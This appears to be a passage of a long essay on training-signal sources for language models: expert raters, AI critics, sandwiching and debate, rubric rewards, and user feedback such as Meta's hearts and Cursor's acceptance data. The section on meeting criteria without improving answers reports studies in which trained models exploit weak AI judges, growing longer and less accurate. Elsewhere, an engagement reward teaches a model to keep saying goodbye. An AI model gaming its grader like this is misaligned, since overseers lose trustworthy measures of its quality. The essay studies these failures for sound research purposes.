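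Medicine has far more practitioners, but expert raters are still in short supply. The study of clinical AI tools had a pool of 3,600 questions from 36 specialties, and its 149 physicians rated 620 of them at least once, covering 30 specialties. The researchers may not have needed ratings for the whole pool, but six specialties received none.

Experts' biases are also harder to average out when the pool of experts is small. If only five people can judge a problem and three of them trained in the same research group, a majority vote may reproduce that group's opinion.

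Credentials show what people know, but not how carefully they will work on the two-hundredth comparison of the week. Raters can now easily save effort by asking a chatbot. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated in 2023 that 33–46% of the crowdworkers they hired to summarize medical abstracts had used a language model to do it.

Those were lay workers, but programs that recruit experts have had similar trouble. In 2025, *Inc.* reported on internal Scale AI documents about a program that was supposed to provide experts to help train Google's models. According to the documents, contributors had submitted gibberish, incorrect information and text generated by ChatGPT. Scale said it had safeguards to remove such work before it reached customers. The reports don't establish how common such submissions are among properly vetted specialists.

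Even a moderate amount of cheating can be expensive. Suppose an expert judges a set of hard pairs correctly 80% of the time and a chatbot does so 55% of the time. If 30% of the votes sold as the expert's actually come from the chatbot, average accuracy falls to

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.55 = 0.725

By the earlier formula, the developer then needs about 2.2 times as many votes for a reliable majority. The damage could be worse in practice, because a chatbot tends to repeat its mistakes, and these may be the ones the developer hired experts to correct.

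The usual checks on raters don't reliably catch someone who pastes each pair into a chatbot. Such a rater may give the same answer when a pair is repeated, and so appear attentive. Pairs with known answers expose them only when the chatbot gets those pairs wrong. A developer can select expert-verified questions that current models fail, but the supply shrinks as models improve. Supervised computers and recorded explanations would help, but they would make experts even more expensive.

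### Experts with AI critics

Experts who secretly use AI spoil the data, but developers can also give them AI help openly. An early example was OpenAI's CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to point out mistakes in code that ChatGPT had written. McAleese and colleagues, who describe it in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), had contractors insert subtle bugs into code and describe each one, so the team knew what a good critique should mention.

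CriticGPT caught more bugs than contractors who were paid to review code, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone. They raised fewer false alarms because they could still tell which of the bugs it reported were real, even though they no longer found most of the bugs themselves.

Some invented numbers show why this division of labor helps, and when it stops helping. Suppose 10 of 100 answers contain a serious error, and an expert working alone finds 5 of them. An AI critic flags 8 of the 10, along with 18 of the 90 sound answers. The expert then checks only the flagged passages:

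| Expert's accuracy on flagged passages | Real errors confirmed | Sound answers wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7.2 | 1.8 |
| 70% | 5.6 | 5.4 |
| 50% | 4.0 | 9.0 |

An expert who can reliably check a specific complaint finds more errors with the critic than without it. An expert who can only guess confirms fewer real errors with the critic and rejects many good answers. Critiques therefore help experts search for errors, but experts must still decide whether each complaint is correct. They can catch the two errors that the critic missed only by reading the rest of the answer.

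More recent studies have tested AI help for physicians. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) reports a randomized study of 101 US physicians managing cases that generalists had sent to specialists for advice. They did better with a chat interface to GPT-5.4 than with conventional resources alone, even though some who had the chatbot never used it. In a smaller study of practice recommendations, nine primary care physicians revised their plans after reading an AI system's suggestions, which raised their adherence to guidelines to 70%. They accepted only some of the suggestions and made few inappropriate additions.

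These physicians were deciding on treatment, so the results are only indirect evidence about preference data. A useful rater must also do more than outperform an unaided physician. If the physician just adopts the AI's view, the developer has paid for a rating it could have got from the AI for almost nothing. An aided expert adds information only by rightly overruling the AI. According to the calculation at the start of this section, those cases become rarer as the AI improves, unless the expert knows when to defer.

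A developer can measure whether an expert still contributes by recording the expert's choices before and after they see the AI's critique, on pairs with known answers. If the expert nearly always changes a choice to match the AI's view, rather than to oppose it, and the final choices are no more accurate than the AI's own, the expert has stopped contributing on that kind of question.

### Sandwiching

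If experts will eventually run out, developers need to know in advance whether people can supervise a model that knows more than they do. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, proposed a way to study this in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). The idea is to choose a task on which the model is "sandwiched" between two groups of people, being more capable than one and less capable than the other. For medical advice, the test might go like this:

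1. Choose a model that knows more medicine than lay people but less than specialists.
2. Have lay people train or supervise it, using any tools they like, such as AI critiques, but without help from specialists.
3. Have specialists judge the resulting answers.
4. If the answers are about as good as those from a model that specialists supervised, the lay people's method worked.

The specialists here test a method and supply no training data. Testing takes far fewer of their judgments than labeling a whole dataset would. If the method works, a developer could then have specialists use it to supervise a model that knows more than they do.

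Related experiments have had some success. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had people choose between two answers to a question about a story they hadn't read. Two copies of a model that had read the story argued for opposite answers and could quote from it. People chose correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% without the debate.

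People in Wen's study read only one model's argument for one answer, whereas in the debates each argument had an opponent with a reason to expose its weaknesses. Developers might get better judgments from raters of any kind by showing them the best case against each answer. This worked for questions about a story, where a short quotation can show which answer is right, but it may work less well when the evidence is too long or technical for the rater to follow.

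Sandwiching could also undermine the case for hiring experts. If lay raters with good tools can supervise a model almost as well as specialists, a developer needs specialists mainly to confirm this and can go back to cheaper raters for most of the data. The specialists' own votes are still worth paying for if the tools don't help lay raters that much.

The method works only while some people still outperform the model. On the physics calculations in TheoPhysEval, there may soon be no such people. Researchers can create an artificial knowledge gap by hiding information from the raters, as Khan's team did with the stories, or by weakening the model. But a method that helps people catch up with someone who has read the story may not help them judge an answer that no human could have worked out. A developer who relies on it for such answers would be extrapolating, with no expert to check the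 result.

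## From choosing between answers to writing the criteria

A developer who hires experts doesn't have to ask them for votes. A vote between two answers carries at most one bit of information, as much as the result of a fair coin flip. Experts make mistakes, so their votes usually carry less, about 0.28 bits if the expert is right 80% of the time. A vote also leaves out the reason for it. A lawyer who rejects a memo because it relies on a repealed law casts the same vote as one who rejects it because of its layout.

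The lawyer could instead put that knowledge in a form the developer can use again:

- a reference answer, which later answers should match in substance
- a critique, which explains a mistake that may turn up in other answers
- a test, which is a program that checks whether an answer works
- a rubric, like those that physicians wrote for HealthBench, which can grade any answer to the prompt

A reward model also applies old votes to new answers, but it has to infer what the raters were responding to. In a rubric, the expert says so. Rubrics probably go out of date more slowly than votes, too, because they don't depend on how a particular model writes. (They do become useless once every answer meets every criterion.)

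If an expert needs ten minutes to compare two answers and an hour to write a rubric, the rubric takes as long as six comparisons. But a model in training may write 16 answers to the same prompt in a single round, and the rubric can be used to grade all of them.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

Rubric-based reinforcement learning usually works like this:

1. An expert reads a prompt and writes the criteria, giving each a weight. A negative weight marks something an answer should not do.
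2. The model in training writes several answers to the prompt.
3. An AI judge decides whether each answer meets each criterion.
4. A program turns these decisions into a reward for each answer.
5. The reinforcement learning algorithm makes answers with above-average rewards more likely.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the standard formula for step 4:

reward = (sum of the weights of all criteria met) / (sum of the positive weights)

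Totals below zero count as zero. For example, suppose an engineer in California asks whether a clause in their employment contract bars them from joining a competitor. California law makes nearly all such clauses void. A lawyer writes four criteria, and the model writes four memos:

| Criterion | Weight | Memo A | Memo B | Memo C | Memo D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says that the clause is void | +5 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
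| Identifies duties that still apply, such as confidentiality | +3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Explains the next steps in plain language | +2 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cites a court case that doesn't exist | −6 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Reward** | | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 |

Memo B meets all three positive criteria, but the invented case costs it 6 of its 10 points.

GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, subtracts the group's average reward (0.425) from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation (0.29). This gives 1.31 for memo A, −0.09 for B, 0.26 for C and −1.49 for D. Training therefore makes A more likely and D less likely, as the lawyer would want. It also makes C slightly more likely, even though C gets the main question wrong.

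*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* identifies this as a general weakness of weighted sums, because an answer that misses a critical criterion can make up the points on easier ones. One remedy is to group criteria so that an answer gets their points only if it meets all of them. If the lawyer groups the first two, memo C scores only 0.2 and falls below the average.

Real criteria can be very specific. One in *LexRubric* (2026), a test of legal work, gives nine points for citing Article 215 of China's Criminal Law and explaining that the offense concerns trademark labels rather than the goods that carry them.

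Writing criteria that an AI judge will apply correctly takes some practice. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas et al., 2026) describes how experts do this at Surge AI, the data company that criticized Arena's votes. The expert marks an answer by hand and checks that the judge agrees, then edits the answer so that the correct mark changes and checks that the judge's mark changes too. One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the judge flagged "his heart" as alliteration, so the expert had to define the term more precisely.

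The AI judge can be so cheap that nearly all the cost of a rubric is the expert's time. *Autorubric* (2026) reports spending about $12 in total on the judge for a small training run, which used about 320 prompts with expert-curated criteria. The average score on 81 other prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795, but the researchers also used those prompts to choose which version of the model to report, so the true gain may be smaller.

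### Rubrics as Rewards

The best-known experiment of this kind comes from Scale AI, which sells expert data and so has an interest in the result. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters on about 3,500 prompts from HealthBench. They then graded its answers to 1,000 other HealthBench prompts against the physicians' criteria:

| Training signal | Score |
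|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
| AI judge's rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| AI judge's rating after comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| AI-written rubrics, without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubrics | 34.8% |
| AI-written rubrics, based on reference answers | 35.9% |

In all three rubric conditions, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall rating. This worked better in the experiments than adding up weights.

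Physicians' rubrics beat a plain rating by 11 points, but reference answers alone produced much of this gain. Gunjal and colleagues say that even their weakest rubric method significantly beat ratings based on reference answers, but the difference was only 0.3 points, which is too small to mean much.

The rubrics written by another language model did as well as the physicians' when that model was given a reference answer. When it wasn't, its rubrics scored about 3 points lower than the physicians'. This suggests that the medical knowledge mattered more than who wrote the criteria. An expert might therefore provide most of the benefit by writing a good answer and having a model turn it into a rubric.

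Developers may waste expert answers if they only train a model to imitate them. Imitation did worst here, which is consistent with the low scores that physicians' own answers received on HealthBench.

The paper's headline figures, relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on a set of difficult science questions, come from a separate experiment in which language models wrote all the training rubrics. These gains are therefore not evidence for hiring experts to write criteria. They are also measured against a plain 1-to-10 rating, the weaker of the two AI-judge baselines.

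None of the baselines used human preference data, so the experiment can't show whether an hour of a physician's time is more useful for writing criteria or for choosing between answers. None of the 2026 experiments below tests this either.

### Whether experts should write the criteria

Mehta and colleagues at Surge, which sells rubrics written by experts, reported the largest gains in 2026 from training on such rubrics. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on about 900 prompts, each with 10 to 40 criteria. On similar prompts that it hadn't seen, the share of criteria it met rose from 57.9% to 73.4%, nearly matching a model about 60 times larger that hadn't had this training. Its scores on two tests by other organizations rose by 8.4 and 10.1 points.

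These are large gains from so little data, but Mehta and colleagues ran the training only once and didn't train the same model on AI-written rubrics. Most of the prompts involved business writing, scheduling and similar work. For these, the experts needed to be careful and to understand what a user wants, so the results provide little evidence about rubrics in medicine or law.

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI-written rubrics more directly, though only for judging answers. It tested how often AI judges agreed with human preferences on 1,147 pairs of answers. Judges that wrote their own rubrics were right about 58% of the time. With human-written rubrics, they were right about 27 percentage points more often, and more computing power didn't close that gap.

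But the researchers deliberately chose difficult pairs, so the human advantage is probably smaller on ordinary ones. In many of the chosen pairs, the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident, and some conventional reward models did worse than chance. Human authors did particularly well at identifying requirements the prompt left unstated, such as rest breaks on a walking tour for elderly people.

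AI-written rubrics also leave out much of what specialists include. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that they missed fine-grained clinical criteria. In finance, *FinAutoRubric* (2026) reports that its AI-written rubrics matched 41% to 81% of experts' criteria, including the correct figure, depending on the test. Rubrics from other methods often named the right item but not its value. If a rubric lists only "the company's operating margin", an answer with the wrong margin will still get credit.

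In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) at the data company Handshake AI tried to improve AI-written rubrics by checking them against real answers. Their method drafts five rubrics and keeps the one that best separates a strong model's answers from a weak model's. It then looks for missing criteria and deletes any that weak answers meet more often than strong ones. A model trained with these rubrics scored about 3 points higher on HealthBench than one trained with the best competing AI method. The researchers didn't train a model on physicians' rubrics for comparison.

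The resulting rubrics still produced quite different rankings from the experts' rubrics. When both were used to rank the same eight models' answers, the average correlation between the rankings was 0.43 across four tests, where 1 would mean identical rankings. It's hard to know how bad this is without knowing how well two experts' rubrics would agree. Even so, Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review AI-written rubrics.

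Experts probably don't need to write every criterion from scratch. A developer could have them write reference answers for some prompts and correct AI-written rubrics for others. Nobody has yet shown which division of labor produces the best model for a given budget.

### Meeting the criteria without improving the answer

A model can raise its rubric score by exploiting the judge's mistakes. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by training models on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one. Every 25 rounds, they had three leading models check the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met.

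With the weak judge, all three models rejected 39% of the new marks in medicine, by weight, at the start of training and 65% at the end. The trained model's score from the weak judge kept rising, but its HealthBench score peaked partway through training and then lost a quarter of its gain. With the stronger judge, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21%.

The judges' most common mistake was to pass answers that met only half of a two-part criterion. The LexRubric criterion above asks for both a citation and an explanation, so a lenient judge might pass an answer that has only the citation. Splitting criteria helps, but Mehta and colleagues warn that splitting them too finely can give partial credit to confidently wrong answers. They recommend splitting criteria into the smallest units that are still meaningful.

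These results also cast some doubt on *Rubrics as Rewards*, which used GPT-4o-mini as the judge both in training and in the final test. If the model learned to exploit that judge, doing so would also have raised its test score. A sensible precaution is to have a stronger judge from another company check the answers, which *Rubric Dropout* (2026) also does to measure how much a training judge overrates a model.

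A better judge doesn't fix a rubric that leaves out what matters. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model trained with the stronger judge with the original model. When the three leading models judged by the rubric, they preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts. When they judged without the rubric, they preferred the original's on 78.4%. This table shows how their ratings without the rubric changed, on a 7-point scale:

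| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall | −1.02 |

About 90% of the weight in these rubrics rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 9% went to avoiding faults, such as false statements. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, and more of those claims were wrong.

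The training rubrics here were mostly AI-generated, so expert authorship may reduce this problem, but it doesn't remove it. Physicians wrote HealthBench's rubrics, and 76% of the weight still rewards what an answer includes. Listing what a good answer should contain is much easier for an expert than listing every way an answer could go wrong.

Gunjal and colleagues found that removing the negative criteria from their training rubrics made no difference to the HealthBench score. A test that mostly rewards answers for what they include would have trouble detecting harm from this change, so the result doesn't show that negative criteria are unnecessary.

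The judges without rubrics were also AI models, and Mahmoud and colleagues ran each training condition only once. Still, the result gives developers a good reason to keep collecting some overall preferences. A physician comparing two complete answers can object to a fault that nobody thought to put in the rubric.

### What AI judges cannot grade

A rubric's usefulness depends on the judge that applies it. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a vendor's summary of the study *No Free Labels* (2025), AI judges graded answers poorly when they couldn't answer the questions themselves. The study tested this with 1,200 human-labeled answers, including some to finance questions. The judges agreed with the human labels much more often when they were given a good answer written by a person.

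Experts can help an AI judge by putting the correct answer into the criterion. One rubric in *Rubrics as Rewards* concerns a patient with a dangerous excess of acid in the blood. The standard formula gives a dose of 780 units of sodium bicarbonate, but giving it all at once is risky, so the rubric requires a response to recommend about 150 units over the first four hours. A judge can check for that figure without understanding the treatment, but it needs medical knowledge to apply a criterion such as "contains no false claims", which may be one reason rubrics have so few criteria of this kind.

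*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that AI judges often ignored the reference answer they were given when it conflicted with what they had learned in training. This is worrying because an expert's correction is most valuable when models are wrong. But the researchers created these conflicts by swapping in other reference answers, some of them implausible, so the results don't show how often a judge would reject a correct answer from an expert.

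Older studies also found that AI judges and specialists disagreed. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024), an AI judge agreed with experts on 60% of comparisons in mental health and 64% in dietetics, while the experts agreed with each other on 72% and 75%. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) found that an AI judge's grades for answers to a Polish legal qualifying exam differed substantially from the examiners'. Current models are much stronger, so the gaps may have narrowed.

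Using several judges is a weaker safeguard than it seems. Gehrmann had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judge whether summaries were faithful to their source articles. The two models agreed with each other 89% of the time, compared with 73% for human raters. Yet an older program trained for this task matched the human labels better than either model did, so the two models evidently shared many mistakes.

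Literary taste is difficult in a different way, because there is no answer to put in the rubric. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) introduced WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,800 pairs of creative passages in English and Chinese. Trained annotators had scored them for originality, style and emotional effect, and the researchers removed passages with obvious errors. Fourteen language models, asked simply to pick the better passage, were right 53.9% of the time on average. Conventional reward models averaged 52.7%. (Two of the four have identical published scores in seven of eight English genres, which looks like a copying error, so the second average may be slightly off.)

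Some models did much better than the averages. The best of the fourteen language models was right 68.7% of the time in English. A small reward model that writes out its reasoning before choosing reached 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese, although two similar models scored between 50% and 63%. AI judges can therefore sometimes succeed at judging literary taste, but a developer can't assume that a particular one will.

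For this kind of work, votes may remain more worth buying than rubrics. A trained reader can often say which of two stories is better, and even why, without being able to write a rubric in advance that would identify it.

### When a program can do the marking

Gunjal and colleagues point out that a verifiable reward is a rubric with only one criterion, which a program can check.

Human preferences are unnecessary when such a check covers everything that matters. If a proof checker accepts a proof of the right statement, neither a mathematician's opinion of its correctness nor a lay rater's adds anything, so there is no need to choose between experts and random users for these tasks.

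Few checks are that complete. IFEval, a popular test of whether models follow instructions, uses programs to check requirements such as a word limit or a ban on commas. Mehta and colleagues note that nonsense can pass. Code may also work correctly but be impossible to maintain, and a correct final answer may follow from faulty reasoning. A developer who cares about coherence, maintainability or sound reasoning needs another signal alongside the test.

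Pass-or-fail rewards can also leave the model with nothing to learn. If the answers to a prompt all pass or all fail, they get the same reward and none becomes more likely. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, give the chance of this for a group of *G* answers, each with a probability *p* of passing:

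*p*^*G* + (1 − *p*)^*G*

If each of eight answers has a 10% chance of passing, all eight get the same result 43% of the time. If each has a 99% chance, this happens 92% of the time. Even when all eight fail, a rubric can still distinguish a near miss from a hopeless answer.

Bansal and colleagues, at the investment company Vanguard, tested this on a model that rewrites questions so that a search engine finds better documents. Experts graded about 100 rewritten questions and explained their grades. The researchers turned the explanations into four weighted criteria that an AI judge could apply to any question. They combined the judge's score with an automatic measure of whether the search had found the answer.

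The combined reward distinguished between answers in 44% of groups, compared with 6.5% for a pass-or-fail reward. The trained model was up to 6% better at getting the answer into the top three search results. This is an attractive use of experts, since 100 judgments supplied criteria for training on about 79,000 questions. But the questions came from a general-knowledge dataset, not from finance. The automatic measure also gave partial credit, so it is unclear how much the experts contributed.

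Rubrics and automatic checks can work well together. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a study in which combining verifiable rewards for closed problems with rubrics for open-ended ones worked better than using either alone. Experts still have to write and correct the answer keys for verifiable tasks, as the physics studies showed.

### What companies are buying

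In September 2025, *Business Insider* reported that Elon Musk's company xAI had laid off at least 500 people, about a third of its data annotation team. These workers, called AI tutors, labeled and wrote data for training the chatbot Grok. The company told them it was cutting back on generalists and giving priority to specialists. It also announced that it would expand its team of specialist tutors tenfold.

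Before the layoffs, xAI tested its tutors in subjects such as coding, finance and medicine, and in less academic specialties, including Grok's personality. This fits a definition of expertise based on performance at a task, though it isn't public how well the tests predicted the quality of the tutors' work.

The decision shows that xAI thought specialists were worth paying for, but the company published no comparison to show whether they made Grok better. Tutors also did many kinds of work, so the change involved more than replacing laypeople's votes with experts' votes.

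Other laboratories hire specialists through intermediaries. Mercor, one of the largest, says it pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to a *New York Times* article by Lora Kelley that The Star ran as *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That is nearly $1.5 billion a year, or about $133 per contractor per day.

Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports that rates for this kind of work reach $150 an hour or more. At $150 an hour, $133 pays for 53 minutes. Most of Mercor's contractors must therefore be working very few hours or earning much less than the top rate, so the advertised rate is a poor guide to what someone can expect to earn in a month.

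Experts often do much more than choose between answers. At Surge, an expert invents a realistic task, then writes a reference answer and the criteria. A second expert reviews the work, and a senior reviewer settles any disagreement. Tkachenko and colleagues note that some datasets of this kind have needed hundreds of physicians or bankers.

Tara Milutis, a reporter for Bianet, found that the workers included corporate professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees. Others had full-time jobs and did the work in their spare time. The platforms also recruit lawyers, programmers and journalists. Milutis describes even the most qualified as expendable, and Kelley points out that they are helping to make their own jobs obsolete.

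This insecurity could also affect the data. Workers who worry about losing a project may be reluctant to admit that a task is outside their field or that neither answer is good. A developer could reduce this risk by paying them for declining tasks they can't judge.

Laboratories don't publish how much of their training signal comes from expert votes, rubrics, reference answers, automatic checks or users' clicks, or how they weight each source. Mercor's total doesn't separate the kinds of data purchased either. A company could spend nearly all of its human-data budget on specialists and still train on millions of free reactions from users. The spending shows strong demand for expertise, but not whether expert preferences have replaced anyone else's.

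## What users know that experts do not

Developers collect ratings to measure how good responses are, to learn what people want, and sometimes to let people decide how a model should behave. The argument for experts is based on the first purpose, for which the most accurate rater is best. Expertise helps much less with the other two.

### What a rating is for

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles that raters can play:

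- Extension: raters apply the developer's own judgment to cases the developer has no time to decide. A developer who disagrees with a rater can simply overrule them.
- Evidence: raters know something the developer doesn't, either about the facts or about what a community thinks. A developer who ignores them is throwing away information.
- Authority: raters are entitled to decide because they represent the people the model will affect. Their decision counts even if the developer thinks it is mistaken.

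The argument for experts applies only when raters are there to provide evidence, and only when that evidence is about facts. When raters are there to extend the developer's judgment, the best raters can predict what the developer would say. OpenAI screened its InstructGPT contractors partly for agreement with its researchers, and Coyne quotes the company's description of the result as "we are aligning to our preferences". Experts also have no special claim to the job if raters are there to exercise authority, because a group gets its authority from being a random or representative sample of the population and from the developer's agreement to follow its decisions.

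How to interpret disagreement also depends on the raters' role. If two pharmacists disagree about a dose, at least one is probably wrong, and frequent disagreement suggests poor data. But two citizens who disagree about how a chatbot should discuss abortion may both be doing exactly what the developer asked. Coyne considers extension and authority incompatible because a company that removes raters for disagreeing with it can't claim that the public decided.

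### A physician, a patient and the public

Suppose a chatbot explains how to take a new blood thinner. A physician or pharmacist should judge whether the dose is right, because that is a matter of fact. Patients' votes add little and may do harm if many patients share a misconception.

Whether the explanation was understandable is also a matter of fact, but the patient has better evidence about it than the physician and, since expertise depends on the task, is the expert here. A physician who has used the vocabulary for 20 years may not notice which sentence confuses a newcomer. Still, patients can feel sure they have understood and then take two tablets instead of one. A developer would learn more by asking patients what they would do next, and having a pharmacist check their replies, than by asking whether they understood.

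Suppose a user asks the chatbot whether assisted dying is wrong. The model's policy could be to argue for a view, set out several, or decline to answer. Physicians know how often a prognosis turns out to be mistaken, and the people choosing the policy should hear that, but it doesn't determine which policy is right. If 55% of the public favors one policy, the majority of about 270 randomly chosen people will favor it too 95% of the time, by the earlier formula. Choosing 270 physicians instead wouldn't make the result more accurate, because medical training doesn't make people more typical of the public.

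Coyne would also use a representative group to decide whether a model should say who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer. This case is harder than Coyne's short discussion suggests, because a vote for refusal would have the model withhold a well-established fact. The developer would then have to choose between respecting the vote and informing the user.

### Training on heart emojis

Companies still train models on users' reactions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used the hearts that users can add to its chatbot's answers. Only about one answer in 1,000 gets a heart. The team trained a reward model on a million answers, a tenth of them with hearts, to predict the chance that an answer would receive one. They then combined its score with those of two other reward models, for helpfulness and safety, trained on data from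 paid annotators.

Meta tested three versions of the chatbot on real users, with at least a million prompts each. The versions differed only in how much weight the hearts received during training:

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain means an increase from 100 to about 128 hearts per 100,000 answers. Hearts are so rare that even with a million prompts, the smaller gain remained uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7% to 18.7%.

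People often add a heart as they end a conversation. In the training data, answers containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to have one, so the model learned to say goodbye. The version trained with the most weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye turn after turn when a user's message was unclear. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. Han and colleagues write in their introduction that hearts rose by up to 28% while helpfulness and safety held up, but the version with that gain lost 16% of its helpfulness score, and its safety score also fell.

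The extra hearts came mainly from role-playing, relationship support and casual chat. Users' enjoyment matters a lot in these conversations, and an expert would have trouble predicting it. But the reward model was poor at telling true answers from false ones, and it gave low scores to some appropriate refusals. Hearts therefore have the same weakness as the thumbs-up clicks that contributed to the flattering GPT-4o update.

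The reward model forecast users' reactions very well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. Meta chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot a week or two later. That makes hearts useful to Meta, although people also return to products that do them little good.

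### Learning from complaints

In follow-up messages, users often explain what went wrong, whereas a heart doesn't show what they liked. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o classify users' messages in WildChat, a collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations. In about 27% of the messages, the user tried the same request again and added feedback, such as a correction or a clarification. Only 1.25% were praise.

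Early attempts to train on these messages had mixed results. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, collected answers that users had complained about and had GPT-4o-mini write new ones, with or without seeing the complaint. They trained two small models on each set. On MT-Bench, a test of 80 mostly short questions, models trained on the answers written with the complaint scored higher in three of four comparisons. On WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests, they scored lower in all four, in one case 31.8 compared with 51.7. Liu and colleagues suggest that training on complaints may teach a model to guess at unstated wishes when it should be following clear instructions.

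Praise was no safer to train on. Prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, partly because users praised models for complying with requests the models should have refused.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, blame AI judges for the disappointing results. They planted errors in strong answers to 500 difficult prompts and asked Gemini 3 Flash to improve them. It fixed the error 86.3% of the time on its own and 95.6% of the time when simulated feedback explained what to fix. In a smaller test, feedback saying only that the answer was wrong raised the rate to 89.7%. When only the revision made with feedback had fixed the error, a stronger Gemini model acting as judge preferred that revision just 54.6% of the time. In the other cases it chose the uncorrected answer or called a tie.

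When the complaints came from real conversations, feedback raised the share of fixed problems from 70% to 89%, and the judge preferred the fixed answer only 34% of the time. These figures are less reliable because the test was whether a revision addressed the user's complaint, which favors a model that has read the complaint, and because the AI grader's verdicts agreed poorly with a human's (kappa 0.24). Don-Yehiya and colleagues didn't train any models. Their results cast doubt on the negative findings, which also relied on AI judges, but don't overturn them.

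Their data also show why users' complaints need sorting. Only about half of the real complaints would apply to anyone asking the same question. The rest were personal, as when someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. An expert chef couldn't have known that, but a developer who trained on the complaint without noting who made it would push the model toward giving everyone vegan pasta recipes.

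Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, had more success with a method that needs no judge or rewritten answers:

1. Take an answer and the user's next message.
2. Calculate how likely the model was to write each word of the answer.
3. Show the model the user's next message and calculate this again.
4. Make the words that became more likely more probable in future, and the others less probable.

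The training signal for each word is

log(probability with the user's message / probability without it)

In one example, a user asks for a yes or no, and the model replies "YES, water is wet." The user objects that they wanted only yes or no. Suppose the probability of adding "water" falls from 60% to 5% when the model's input includes the objection (these numbers are invented). The training signal for that word is then log(0.05/0.6), or about −2.5, and because it is negative, training discourages the extra words.

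In one study, training an 8-billion-parameter model on 14,000 real conversations raised its scores on all five tests by 0.8 to 2.6 points. A smaller model gained 8.2 points on one test but lost 1.2 on difficult prompts. These gains are encouraging because companies already have this kind of data, but the study didn't compare them with gains from expert data.

Jin and colleagues report larger gains, but users' words account for only part of them. The researchers had a model rewrite unsatisfactory answers using the feedback, then trained it to prefer the rewrites. An AI judge that knew each user's history compared the trained model's answers with ChatGPT's original ones. Training raised the model's win rate from 32.5% to 52.0%. Training on rewrites made without using the feedback raised it to 46.3%, so the users' messages contributed about 6 of the 20 points. On a standard test not tied to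 particular users, they contributed only half a point. We would expect this difference if users mainly know about their own needs.

Filtering mattered even more. Without a reward model to remove bad rewrites and low-quality prompts, the overall gain was 2.5 points instead of 23.4. A developer who trains on users' messages therefore still needs a good way to judge quality, and may need experts to build it.

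### Code that people keep

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains on what programmers do with its models' suggestions. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit, and the programmer presses the Tab key to accept. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate the method with a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

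0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

Under a simplified reward, the model does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and other factors. Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day, and the company could release a new version and collect data for the next one within two hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) but were interrupted less often. An outside expert comparing two pieces of code would not have noticed that benefit.

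By March 2026, Cursor was using a similar method for Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor could release an improved version as often as every five hours. In a test on users, the model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Composer may no longer be Cursor's main model, since the menu on the company's home page, *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software*, now lists Grok under models.

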